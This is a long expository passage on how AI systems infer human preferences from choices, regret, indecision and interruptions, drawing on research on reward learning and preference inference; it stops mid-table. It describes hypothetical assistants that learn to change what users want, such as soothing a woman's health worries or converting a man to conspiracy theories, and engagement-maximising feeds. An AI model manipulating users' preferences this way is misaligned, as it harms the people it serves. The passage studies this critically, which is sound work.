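Regret and surveys show a system that a person disagrees with her earlier choice, but not which of the two views to act on. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, side with the long-term self. They compare a platform to a host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest hoped the host would take it away.

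In their model, a person's reflective side decides whether to open an app, but her impulsive side can keep her there. Each item gives her an average value of v while she still wants to be there, and spending the time elsewhere would give her W. After each item, she still wants more with probability q, and with probability p the item triggers her impulsive side, which makes her watch the next one whether or not she wants more.

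net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. If p is 0, she watches five items on average and gains 5. If the platform raises p to 0.8, she watches nine and gains 1. At p = 0.83 she watches ten and gains nothing, and if p rises any further she stops opening the app. The platform would see use climb steadily until she quit. If it had instead raised q to 0.9 and kept p at 0, she would have watched ten items and gained 10. A well-meaning platform that sees only session length cannot tell the ten-item session that gains her nothing from the one that gains her 10.

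Siding with the reflective self works for crisps, but not when the plan was a mistake. Someone who vows to answer email throughout a holiday, then spends an afternoon swimming with her children, may be glad she gave in. Reflective choices also have biases. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated wishes, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came mostly from showing fewer tweets by political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. They had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, so a larger pool might give a better result.

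The problem is harder when the system can change what someone wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than encouraging her to eat well. She would then be content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

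Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences a system should serve, and find that each fails in at least one case. The table covers the main positions.

| Who decides | Argument for it | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | The system has no direct reason to change what she wants | It holds her to views she has outgrown |
| The self at each moment | She is the one living through it | The system can gain by making her easier to please |
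| The later self | People often judge better in retrospect | Any manipulation is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| The informed self | It removes mistakes and biases | Someone has to decide which self is the informed one |
| The self without the system's influence | It aims to rule out manipulation | It also gives up changes for the better, such as those a tutor or therapist brings about |
| Every possible self, by agreement | No self ends up worse off | The only option they all accept may be to do nothing |

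Two of their examples show how this happens. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present standards, and each one after that scores +100 by his new standards. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his earlier self will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

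Hindsight feedback of the kind Liang and colleagues collect comes closest to serving the later self. It stops an assistant from gaining by misleading a customer about a television, but it would not stop the assistant from gaining by changing what she wants from one.

A system also cannot find the right answer from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the figures could be identical if Bob dreaded a course of therapy but came to value it, and many people would then want the system to persuade him. Their proposal accepts influence only if every self Bob could become would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. Under this rule, the system would do nothing in either case.

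The woman who asked her assistant to refuse her future requests foresaw, like Beth, that she would want the food and tried to prevent herself from having it. That gives the assistant better grounds for refusing than a record of healthy orders would. It should still ask what has changed, because if her doctor has since told her that she can eat normally, her new request may reflect new information rather than temptation.

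## What does it mean when someone does not choose?

When a traveller switches hotels, a system has two choices to learn from. If she compares a family visit with a first trip to Japan and books neither, the system has no choice to learn from and has to infer which of six possible reasons she had for not booking.

| Why she does not choose | Example | What would help her choose |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Two identical rooms cost the same | A small discount on either, or a coin toss |
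| Incomparability | She has no ranking of the family visit and Japan | Perhaps a large improvement to one, but not a small one |
| Inner conflict | She feels strongly pulled towards both | Time to reflect, or a plan that includes both |
| Missing information | She doesn't know whether her mother will be at home | A phone call |
| Reluctance to be responsible | She is booking for friends who may blame her | Letting someone else decide |
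| Effort of choosing | The site lists forty tours | A shorter list |

Inner conflict and incomparability often go together, but they are different. Someone may feel torn between two options and still discover a ranking after a night's sleep, or have no ranking and feel calm about it.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the traveller faces the same choice many times, β is 1, and she picks each trip 50% of the time. The airline then cuts the fare to Japan, which makes that trip worth 1 more to her. If she was indifferent, she should now pick Japan 73% of the time. If the trips are incomparable, she may still pick it about 50% of the time.

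A share that stays near 50% doesn't prove incomparability, because she may be choosing carelessly. At β = 0.1, the discount would raise the share only to 52%. To check, a designer can also offer her a choice between the cheaper and original trips to Japan. Katz, in *Incommensurable choices and the problem of moral ignorance*, describes a buyer who dithers between a Toyota and a Honda but easily chooses between two such Hondas when one costs a few dollars less. If the traveller takes the cheaper trip over the original 73% of the time, the Boltzmann rule requires her to pick it over the family visit 73% of the time too, so no reward function allows that share to stay at 50%.

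Even this pattern has another explanation. How much she values family relative to travel may vary from day to day by far more than the discount is worth. If the difference in value between the trips has a standard deviation ten times the value of the discount, the discount raises Japan's share only from 50% to 54%, even though she would always take the cheaper of two identical trips. Her choices alone can't show whether she has no ranking or one that keeps changing. Reliably telling 73% from 50% also takes about 35 choices, and few people choose that many holidays.

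In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok stated the idea behind the test in general terms. If someone is indifferent between two options and prefers a third to one of them, she must also prefer it to the other. The traveller prefers the cheaper Japan trip to the original one but not to the family visit, so she wasn't indifferent between the original trip and the visit. Their theory is hard to apply to a booking log because it requires knowing every option she would have been willing to take, and the log contains only the one she took.

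### Does a hidden ranking exist?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce presented a version of this argument in 1958, a year before he published the choice rule behind the Boltzmann model. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known version in 1986, when he imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, which seems wrong.

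One objection is that a ranking exists but the person doesn't know it. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You may judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you might not know, since you have tasted the drinks and the question is only how they taste to you.

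This reply is weaker for careers, where people can easily be wrong, so Chang adds a more abstract argument about a legal career and a career in philosophy. The legal career is better if its salary is high enough and worse if its salary is low enough. If we assume that a single dollar can never turn the worse of two such different careers into the better one, there must be a salary at which neither is better. The careers can't be equally good at that salary, because adding 50 cents would then make the legal career better and removing 50 cents would make it worse. Those two salaries are only a dollar apart, so this would contradict the assumption.

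The argument resembles the puzzle about baldness, in which no single hair seems to make the difference between being bald and not. John Broome and others therefore think that "better than" is merely vague in such cases. Chang acknowledges the resemblance and argues separately that these are not borderline cases. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl also object, on linguistic grounds. In *The case for comparability*, they argue that for any comparative, such as "taller" or "better", one of two things it applies to must be at least as tall or as good as the other. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to some of their arguments.

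Chang argues that the options in a hard case can still be comparable, because they can be *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. In her example, Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. If we improve that sculptor in tiny steps until we reach Michelangelo, no single step seems able to make the two artists incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable".

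These disagreements matter little for predicting choices, because a person who doesn't know which career is better may also ignore a small bonus. They matter more for deciding what a system should do next. If the person lacks knowledge, information about the careers could reveal her ranking. If she has no ranking, a system that keeps asking may eventually get an answer, but its questions will have helped create the preference it records.

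### Why people put off choosing

Under the Boltzmann rule, adding an option to a shop's display can only make a customer less likely to leave without buying. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found the opposite in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). In one of their studies, people imagined passing a one-day sale of CD players. 34% chose to wait when the shop offered only a popular Sony for $99, and 46% did when it also offered a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169. Tversky and Shafir attributed the increase to the conflict between a cheaper player and a better one. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* has since revisited the evidence, so a designer should not rely on the exact size of the effect.

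Some of this waiting reflects uncertainty about how to make the trade-off. Dhar (1997) found that people's willingness to choose depended on how much the options differed in attractiveness, and that this effect weakened after they had practised trading the options off against money. The options may also be unattractive, which was the main reason for refusal in Berens and Funke's study. Su (2023) found in *Decide To Defer* that a low average value of the options was the strongest predictor of deferral. Participants also differed a lot, with 28 deferring less than about 20% of their choices and 17 deferring more.

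Deadlines can hide this hesitation. Across the five experiments in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, time pressure reduced deferral when the options were in strong conflict, but not when conflict was low. A booking site that shows a countdown clock would therefore record more choices from the people who are most torn.

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) propose in *Reason-based choice* that people who have to choose also look for a reason they can give to themselves and others. That reason may be one they would otherwise have thought too minor to settle the matter.

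### Flipping a coin for a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues let people decline a moral choice. Participants read the age, drinking habits and number of young dependants of two patients who needed the same kidney. One group of 62 people answered 15 questions and could choose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient. Another group of 60 had to pick.

The people who could flip a coin did so in 30% of their answers. In the table, the favourite is the patient who got more votes on a question. The last column gives the reward difference implied by the pooled answers under a Boltzmann model with β = 1.

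| Treatment of undecided people | Votes for the favourite | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|
| They have to pick a patient | 83% | 1.6 |
| The researcher drops their coin flips | 89% | 2.1 |
| The researcher gives each patient half a vote per flip | 77% | 1.2 |

Neither counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient nor dropping the flips reproduced the result from the group that had to choose. The half votes should have reproduced it if a flip meant indifference. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin picked the favourite about 71% of the time when they had to choose. They leaned towards one patient but didn't think that was enough to decide who should get the kidney.

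McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. The small-improvement test gives opposite results depending on whether people may decline to choose. This could be because people are reluctant to take responsibility, or because they believe a difference of one drink a week is not a fair basis for such a decision.

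The researchers then compared five models of why people flip the coin. Each model gives a score to picking each patient and to flipping the coin, then applies the Boltzmann rule to the three scores. In the "too close" model, the score for picking a patient is that patient's utility minus the other's, and the coin has a fixed score. If the coin's score is 1, the person flips it for 58% of pairs with equal utilities and 27% of pairs whose utilities differ by 2.

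Each person in a new group answered 40 questions, and the researchers used half of the questions to fit the models. The table covers the 106 people who flipped the coin at least once.

| The person flips a coin when | People this model fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients are too close in utility | 29 |
| Both patients have high utility | 22 |
| The patients are too far apart in utility | 11 |
| Both patients have low utility | 8 |
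| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |

A small neural network fitted 30 people best, but its predictions for the typical participant were worse than random guessing. A standard logit model fitted five people best, and random choice fitted one. No single explanation of indecision won, though "too close" did best among the five explanations. The models were fitted to only 20 answers per person, so some of these results may be due to chance, including the odd result for patients who are too far apart.

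Forced answers revealed even less about people's reasons. In another group of 132 people who had to choose, the "too close" and "too far apart" models predicted new answers equally well, although the explanations are opposite.

### Separating conflict from indifference

The conflict model that never won is a demanding one, because it predicts a clear choice only when one patient is better in every respect. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a more flexible version. A person has several priorities, such as saving the most lives and protecting family, each with a weight. The model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately:

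total evidence = evidence for A + evidence for B

net evidence = evidence for A − evidence for B

If the total is below a threshold, the person is indifferent because little is at stake. If the total is high but the net is only a small share of it, she is conflicted. Otherwise she has a clear preference. Indifference here includes any pair of options she hardly cares about, even if she doesn't value them exactly equally.

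Suppose the evidence is 0.05 for A and 0 for B in one choice, and 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B in another. With both thresholds at 0.25, the person is indifferent in the first choice and conflicted in the second. The Boltzmann rule uses only the net evidence, which is 0.05 in both choices, so at β = 10 it predicts that the person will pick A 62% of the time in each.

Flanigan and Si also looked for indecision in interviews by Vijay Keswani and colleagues with 20 people, who each talked through three kidney choices. They found signs of it in 18 of the 20, such as going back and forth or correcting themselves. One participant who had to choose said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

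They then simulated people who had to choose even when undecided. A learning system that assumed the Boltzmann rule estimated how much each person cared about five features of a patient. The table shows how much worse the system's later decisions were, judged by the person's own weights, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options.

| How the person answers when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
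|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favours one patient | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the patient most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers made the average decision only slightly worse, so a developer who checks only average performance might never notice a problem. They did more damage to the learned weights. The system exaggerated the top priority of people who followed that priority when undecided, and where people favoured patients like themselves, it learned that bias.

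Letting the simulated people report indecision made learning much faster. With moderately high thresholds, a system that used these reports had an error of 0.014 in the weights after 100 questions (the largest possible error is 2). A system that dropped undecided answers had an error of 0.34. A system that forced people to choose had an error of 0.16, even though they resolved their indecision exactly as the system assumed. A report of indecision is informative because it places the person near a boundary, which rules out weights that would make the choice easy. Asking undecided people whether they were conflicted or indifferent added almost nothing.

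These gains may be smaller with real people. The simulated people reported their state accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real users might press "can't decide" to avoid thinking. The system also chose its own questions, so it could look for informative cases of indecision. When the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything, forced choices worked better.

### How indecision becomes a preference in a dataset

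Defaults can make the same indecision look like opposite preferences. Suppose a site offers travel insurance to 100 people, of whom 30 want it, 20 don't, and 50 can't decide and leave the box as they find it. If the box starts ticked, 80% appear to choose insurance, but if it starts empty, 70% appear to reject it. The effect is probably strongest when people are most torn, because Tversky and Shafir found that conflict makes people more likely to take the default.

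Treating inaction as consent is even riskier. Suppose an assistant says it will book a trip to Japan unless the traveller objects by noon. If she doesn't reply, she may be unable to decide, or she may not have been looking, as can happen with people supervising robots.

When developers use language models as judges in place of people, the models can rank options that people would leave unranked. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kidney choices like those in the earlier experiment. The models rarely flipped the coin, and rewording that option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. Training four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions made them flip the coin more often, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also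 missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency in GPT-5.2 and three other models. They gave the models someone's ranking of single items and asked which of two sets that person would prefer. When the ranking didn't settle the question, the models almost always chose the set containing the highest-ranked item, even if that was the only item in the set and the other set had 20. On other questions, offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped one model but led another to choose it when the correct answer was clear. Both studies used earlier models, so developers would need to test current ones before using them as judges.

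The harm grows when a system optimises hard for the learned ranking. Suppose it has to allocate 1,000 kidneys, each time choosing between a patient who has three drinks a week and one who has four. If people decided by flipping a coin, each group would get about 500. A system that always picks the patient with the higher score would give all 1,000 to the lighter drinkers, even if their scores were only slightly higher.

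Some preferences also concern the overall pattern of decisions, which single comparisons can't capture. In an example adapted from Flanigan and Si, the traveller has two weeks off and wants to spend one at the coast and one in the mountains, though she slightly prefers the coast. If a system asks about each week separately, she may pick the coast both times. The system would then book two weeks at the coast, which is close to the worst plan by her own standards.

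### Acting without a complete ranking

A system that has to act can pick an option without concluding that the person prefers it. Someone has to get the kidney, and the traveller can't spend the same week in two places, but the system can decide without ranking every option. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing the best option from choosing one that no other option beats. The second rule still works when no option is best, because it only excludes an option if a better one is available.

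In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed how to represent incomplete preferences with numbers. If a person prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets a higher number, but an option can also have a higher number when she has no preference between the two. A system that maximises such a function therefore respects every preference she has. But many functions meet this condition, and using just one would arbitrarily settle the choices she is undecided about.

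A system could instead keep several reward functions and treat one option as preferred to another only if all of them rank it higher. Suppose one function values the family visit at 5 and Japan at 3, another reverses those values, and a discount adds 0.5 to Japan. Both functions rank the discounted trip above the full-price one, but they disagree about whether the family visit is better than either trip. A system using this rule would never book the full-price trip, but could accept either of the other options. A system that treated the two functions as equally likely guesses at her true preferences would average them. It would value the family visit at 4 and the discounted trip at 4.5, so the small discount would make it always choose Japan.

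Keeping several reward functions also handles a puzzle about risk from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A coin toss will decide whether the traveller visits her family or goes to Japan. She can choose a ticket that gives her Japan on heads and her family on tails, or one that swaps the outcomes and adds a small bonus to both. Comparing the tickets outcome by outcome doesn't favour either, because on heads, for example, one gives her Japan and the other gives her a slightly better family visit. Hare argues that she should choose the ticket with the bonus. Both reward functions give that ticket a higher average value, so they support the same choice.

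A series of permissible choices can leave her worse off. She might swap the trip to Japan for the family visit, then swap the visit for a trip to Japan at a higher fare. Broome suggests she should stick to her earlier choice unless she is prepared to disown it. Chang thinks a person can create a new reason to favour one of two options that are on a par by committing to it. An assistant that chooses by coin toss can't make that commitment for her. It should remember the booking so that it doesn't keep switching, but shouldn't count the booking as evidence that she prefers Japan.

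## How can a system separate mistakes from preferences?

The traveller who switched overnight from the station hotel to the harbour hotel may have made a mistake in the evening, in the morning or not at all. To learn from her switch, a system has to decide which. The answer depends on her preferences and how she turns them into choices, and the system can't observe either directly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system cannot separate mistakes from preferences using behaviour alone. In their paper, a *planner* is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including her reasoning, biases and slips. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if together they produce exactly what she did. The table gives four such explanations of the switch.

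| Explanation | Her planner | What she wants | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational change of plan | She chooses well, given what she knows | A quiet room, and she has just read about building work at the station hotel | Keep the harbour booking |
| Lapse | She usually chooses well but slipped this morning | The station hotel | Restore the station booking |
| Wish to do the opposite | She carries out her wishes perfectly | To undo each morning what she booked the evening before | Help her cancel the harbour hotel tomorrow |
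| Everything backwards | She always picks what she likes least | A noisy room | Book the room nearest the building work |

### Why more data and simpler explanations don't help

Watching her for longer would rule out some of these explanations. If she keeps the harbour hotel the next morning, she evidently doesn't want to undo every booking. But however long anyone watches, her behaviour will fit a perfect planner whose reward function gives 1 point for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. It will also fit a planner that ignores rewards and simply does what she does, and that planner is compatible with any reward function.

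Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if a system knew in advance what a person would do in every situation, it couldn't separate her mistakes from her preferences using that knowledge alone. They also show that, whatever the system does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its shortfall from the best achievable result at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible.

Scientists often handle ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Suppose a program that predicts everything the traveller does takes 10,000 lines. Adding "and she wants whatever she does" takes only a few more lines, but adding a sensible account of what she wants takes many more, because it also has to specify the size of each of her mistakes. One of their examples is anchoring,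 in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the program would need to include both sizes.

The simplest explanations therefore include one in which she never makes a mistake and one in which she wants nothing. Even if the system found the sensible account, the backwards version would be about as short, since it needs only two extra minus signs. The argument that sensible accounts are longer is informal, because nobody has precisely defined "sensible" and program lengths depend on the programming language.

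### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem still allows a system to infer preferences under stated assumptions about how people err. People regularly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that people who book a hotel usually want to stay in it.

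Recording pauses and cursor movements doesn't avoid the problem, because they are also behaviour. A system that treats a slow choice as a weak preference already relies on an assumption about how people decide.

Examining how a person reaches a decision might help more than observing the decision alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and think from his confidence that his cards are better. These opposite wants lead to the same call. If she were a computer program, someone could check whether the code calculates the odds or studies the opponent. With a human player, they would first have to work out what the processes in her brain represent.

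### Assuming a particular bias

A designer can assume that people err in a particular way, such as giving in to temptation. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this approach on simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and random noise. They measured how much probability a Bayesian observer gave to each person's true reward function.

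When the observer knew the bias, seven of the eight biases made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. In a driving simulation, the observer had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic the same way under all four, so the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and that probability rose to 50%.

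Alice's doughnut is informative for the same reason. If she were immune to temptation, reaching the café would show only that she preferred it to the doughnut. Because she gave in on the way, an observer who knows how she discounts future rewards can also put an upper limit on the café's value.

Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior. But assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, often worked better than the Boltzmann rule. An approximate model of temptation may therefore be useful if temptation is the real cause. Each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several at once.

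Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour reveals more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly tried to teach people a rule for comparing clips. In both cases, the training might not carry over to new tasks.

### How much damage a wrong model does

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a slightly wrong human model can lead a system to infer a very wrong reward function, so designers can't assume that gradually improving the model will give better results. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, the paper shows how to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. Such a case is unlikely in practice,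 because the person would have to deviate from the model at precisely the actions the system happened to observe.

They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × mismatch between the model and the person

The mismatch measures how badly the model predicts her choices in the situations she encounters. The constant c comes from a condition on how her choices respond to rewards. Roughly, if she prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not make her switch to vanilla. When the condition holds, halving the mismatch halves the limit on the error.

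Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer where the landing pad was. Its error shrank as the researchers changed its human model from a near-perfect pilot towards one trained on the real flights. This is a fairly easy test, because the pad's position is a single number and the "true" human model was an imitation of the pooled flights.

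Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the Boltzmann rule tolerates when data are unlimited. The system still learns the best behaviour if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any worse one. A person who makes occasional false starts meets this condition, but one who usually gives in to temptation does not. If the system also has to rank all the worse behaviours correctly, the only thing it can get wrong is β. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors. The system can tolerate a wrong β only in the long run, since too high a value could lead it to open the wrong door in the corridor after a single step.

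Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed effects of each action, can make the inferred reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. The distance between the two can be about 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1.

A tiny error matters because large rewards and losses can cancel out under the system's assumptions but not under the person's actual preferences. Suppose an act gains someone 90 points today and loses her 100 tomorrow. If the system assumes she values tomorrow's points at 90% of today's, the act is worth zero, so the system could add a thousand copies of this gain and loss to its inferred reward function without changing any prediction. If she actually values tomorrow's points at 91%, those additions are worth −1,000 to her.

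Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of error because two reward functions can have similar numbers but rank all behaviours in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own results describe worst cases over a very wide range of reward functions, and they accept that excluding some of these in advance might restore some guarantees. For a hotel-booking assistant, it seems reasonable to exclude reward functions that add a thousand points for a pleasure and subtract exactly the same amount the next day. Skalse and Abate leave open whether similar results hold for hyperbolic discounting, the usual model of temptation.

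Errors about beliefs can also distort the inferred reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines when a model of an evaluator's beliefs is complete enough to remove the ambiguity in her feedback. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a system has to estimate a situation it can only partly observe. Errors in those estimates add an error to the reward that is separate from the error caused by having too few comparisons, so collecting more comparisons alone would not remove it.

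### Learning how people err from known rewards

A system could instead learn how people err from tasks where their preferences are already known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people, who moved around grids containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, prone to temptation, overconfident or underconfident. Half also acted with random noise.

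For each kind of person, the system trained a neural network to imitate the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 other demonstrations. Another version had no known rewards, but its network started as a near-perfect planner and adjusted from there. The table shows the average share of the available reward each method collected when it acted on the rewards it had inferred.

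| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67% |
| Assume the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

The 3% result illustrates the impossibility theorem, since the system learned almost nothing useful without known rewards or an assumption that people are roughly competent. The learned planners were also imprecise. When people planned perfectly, an exact planner collected 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards collected 87%.

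Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The network came close to the best possible score on the same grid problems, and also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks with very poor demonstrations. They prove that, with enough data, the method makes the best inference that the behaviour allows. However, it requires people to behave the same way in training as they do later.

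That requirement is a problem for studying hesitation and reversals. To know what a real person wants, researchers have to assign her a goal or ask her. Chan and colleagues point out that asking requires assumptions about how accurately people report what they want. A traveller assigned the goal of booking the harbour hotel may not hesitate as she would when spending her own money. The method seems better suited to learning how people mishandle a robot's controls than why they change their holiday plans.

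People's mistakes can also fade as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person whose average shortfall from the best option disappears over time. A system can learn her best option by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But the paper proves that no method can always recover how much she values the other options, because someone who has settled on one hotel no longer shows how much worse the rest are. If she instead keeps making Boltzmann-style errors with a known β, the system can infer those values from how often she makes each error.

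### Using several kinds of feedback and several human models

Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other data. This helps most when different kinds of feedback go wrong for different reasons. In the robot-arm example, where some stops had nothing to do with the plan, a stop raised the probability that the plan was bad from 50% to 71%. If the person also complains about the plan, and the complaint is independent and equally strong evidence, the probability rises to 85%. But if the same misunderstanding about the arm's route led her to both stop it and complain, the probability should stay at 71%.

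A system can also keep several models of a person and compare how well they predict her behaviour. Ordinary updating favours the model that predicts best, even if all of them are wrong. If three equally likely models gave her behaviour probabilities of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, updating would raise the first to 63%. A low probability doesn't prove that a model fits badly, because any particular long sequence of actions is improbable. The system needs to compare the probability a model gives her behaviour with the probability it usually gives behaviour simulated from that same model. If the usual figure is 20% and hers is 1%, that suggests the model fits her badly.

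When every model fits badly, the system can lower its confidence, as the robot arm did when its known features could not explain a push. This check cannot separate explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as the rational change of plan and its backwards version. Separating those requires an assumption made in advance.

### When is it worth asking?

Asking her is often the cheapest way to find out whether a stop was a mistake. In the robot-arm example, resuming the plan is worth +2 if the plan is good and −2 if it is bad, while staying still is worth 0. After the stop, the robot believes that resuming would be harmful with probability 0.71 (more exactly, 0.705), so without an answer it should stay still. A perfect answer would let it resume in the 29.5% of cases where the plan was good:

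value of asking = 0.295 × 2 = 0.59

If the robot doesn't consider that she may have stopped for a reason unrelated to the plan, it wrongly puts the probability of harm at 0.88 and values the same answer at only 0.24. If interrupting her reduces the value of asking by 0.3, the robot will stay silent, although asking would have been worth 0.29 even after that reduction. Because the robot is overconfident about why she stopped, it is less likely to ask the question that would correct its mistake.

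The effect is stronger if her answers are unreliable. Suppose she answers correctly 88% of the time.

| Believed probability of harm | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an answer that is right 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.88 | 0.24 | 0 |

At 0.88, an answer of "carry on" would only bring the robot back to 50%, where resuming and staying still are equally good. No answer could then lead it to a better choice, so it would not ask even if asking had no downside.

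*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models ask only when the answer matters. The 4,320 tasks involved allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching pairs. In some tasks, the model did not know how someone ranked two options, or which goal a group was pursuing. It should act if one choice is right under every possibility, and ask otherwise. In other tasks, the requirements might be impossible to meet together. If they were, the model should propose the least disruptive permitted change to them.

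This rule is simpler than the calculation for the robot arm because it ignores probabilities and the downside of asking. It would require a question at either a 0.71 or a 0.99 chance of harm. The prompts also specify what is unknown, so a model doesn't have to detect its own overconfidence.

GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 93% of the tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should simply have acted. The same was true of 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors. Both models were therefore much better at recognising when they needed to ask or change the requirements than when they didn't.

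Clearer instructions removed most of these errors. In a further test, Li and colleagues used 540 pairs of similar tasks, where only one task in each pair called for a question or a change to the requirements. GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right in 77% of pairs with the original prompts, and in 98% when the prompt specified what each kind of response had to contain. A developer whose assistant asks needless questions should check the instructions before concluding that the model can't tell when an answer matters.

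## What do stops, edits and abandoned sessions tell the makers of AI assistants?

Companies that run AI assistants can record millions of stops, edits and complaints, but they can rarely ask each person what she meant. Much of the published data comes from coding agents, which read, write and run code for a developer.

### Why people interrupt coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns.

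Experienced users may interrupt more often because they supervise the agent differently, not because they are less satisfied. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so a cautious beginner can refuse a bad action without interrupting anything. Newer users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A developer who measured dissatisfaction by the interruption rate would therefore misjudge both groups.

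The reasons for interrupting also varied. Claude inferred them from 500,000 interruptions, so they are a model's interpretation rather than the users' own answers. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why people interrupted | Share | What it suggests about the work so far |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Something was wrong or missing |
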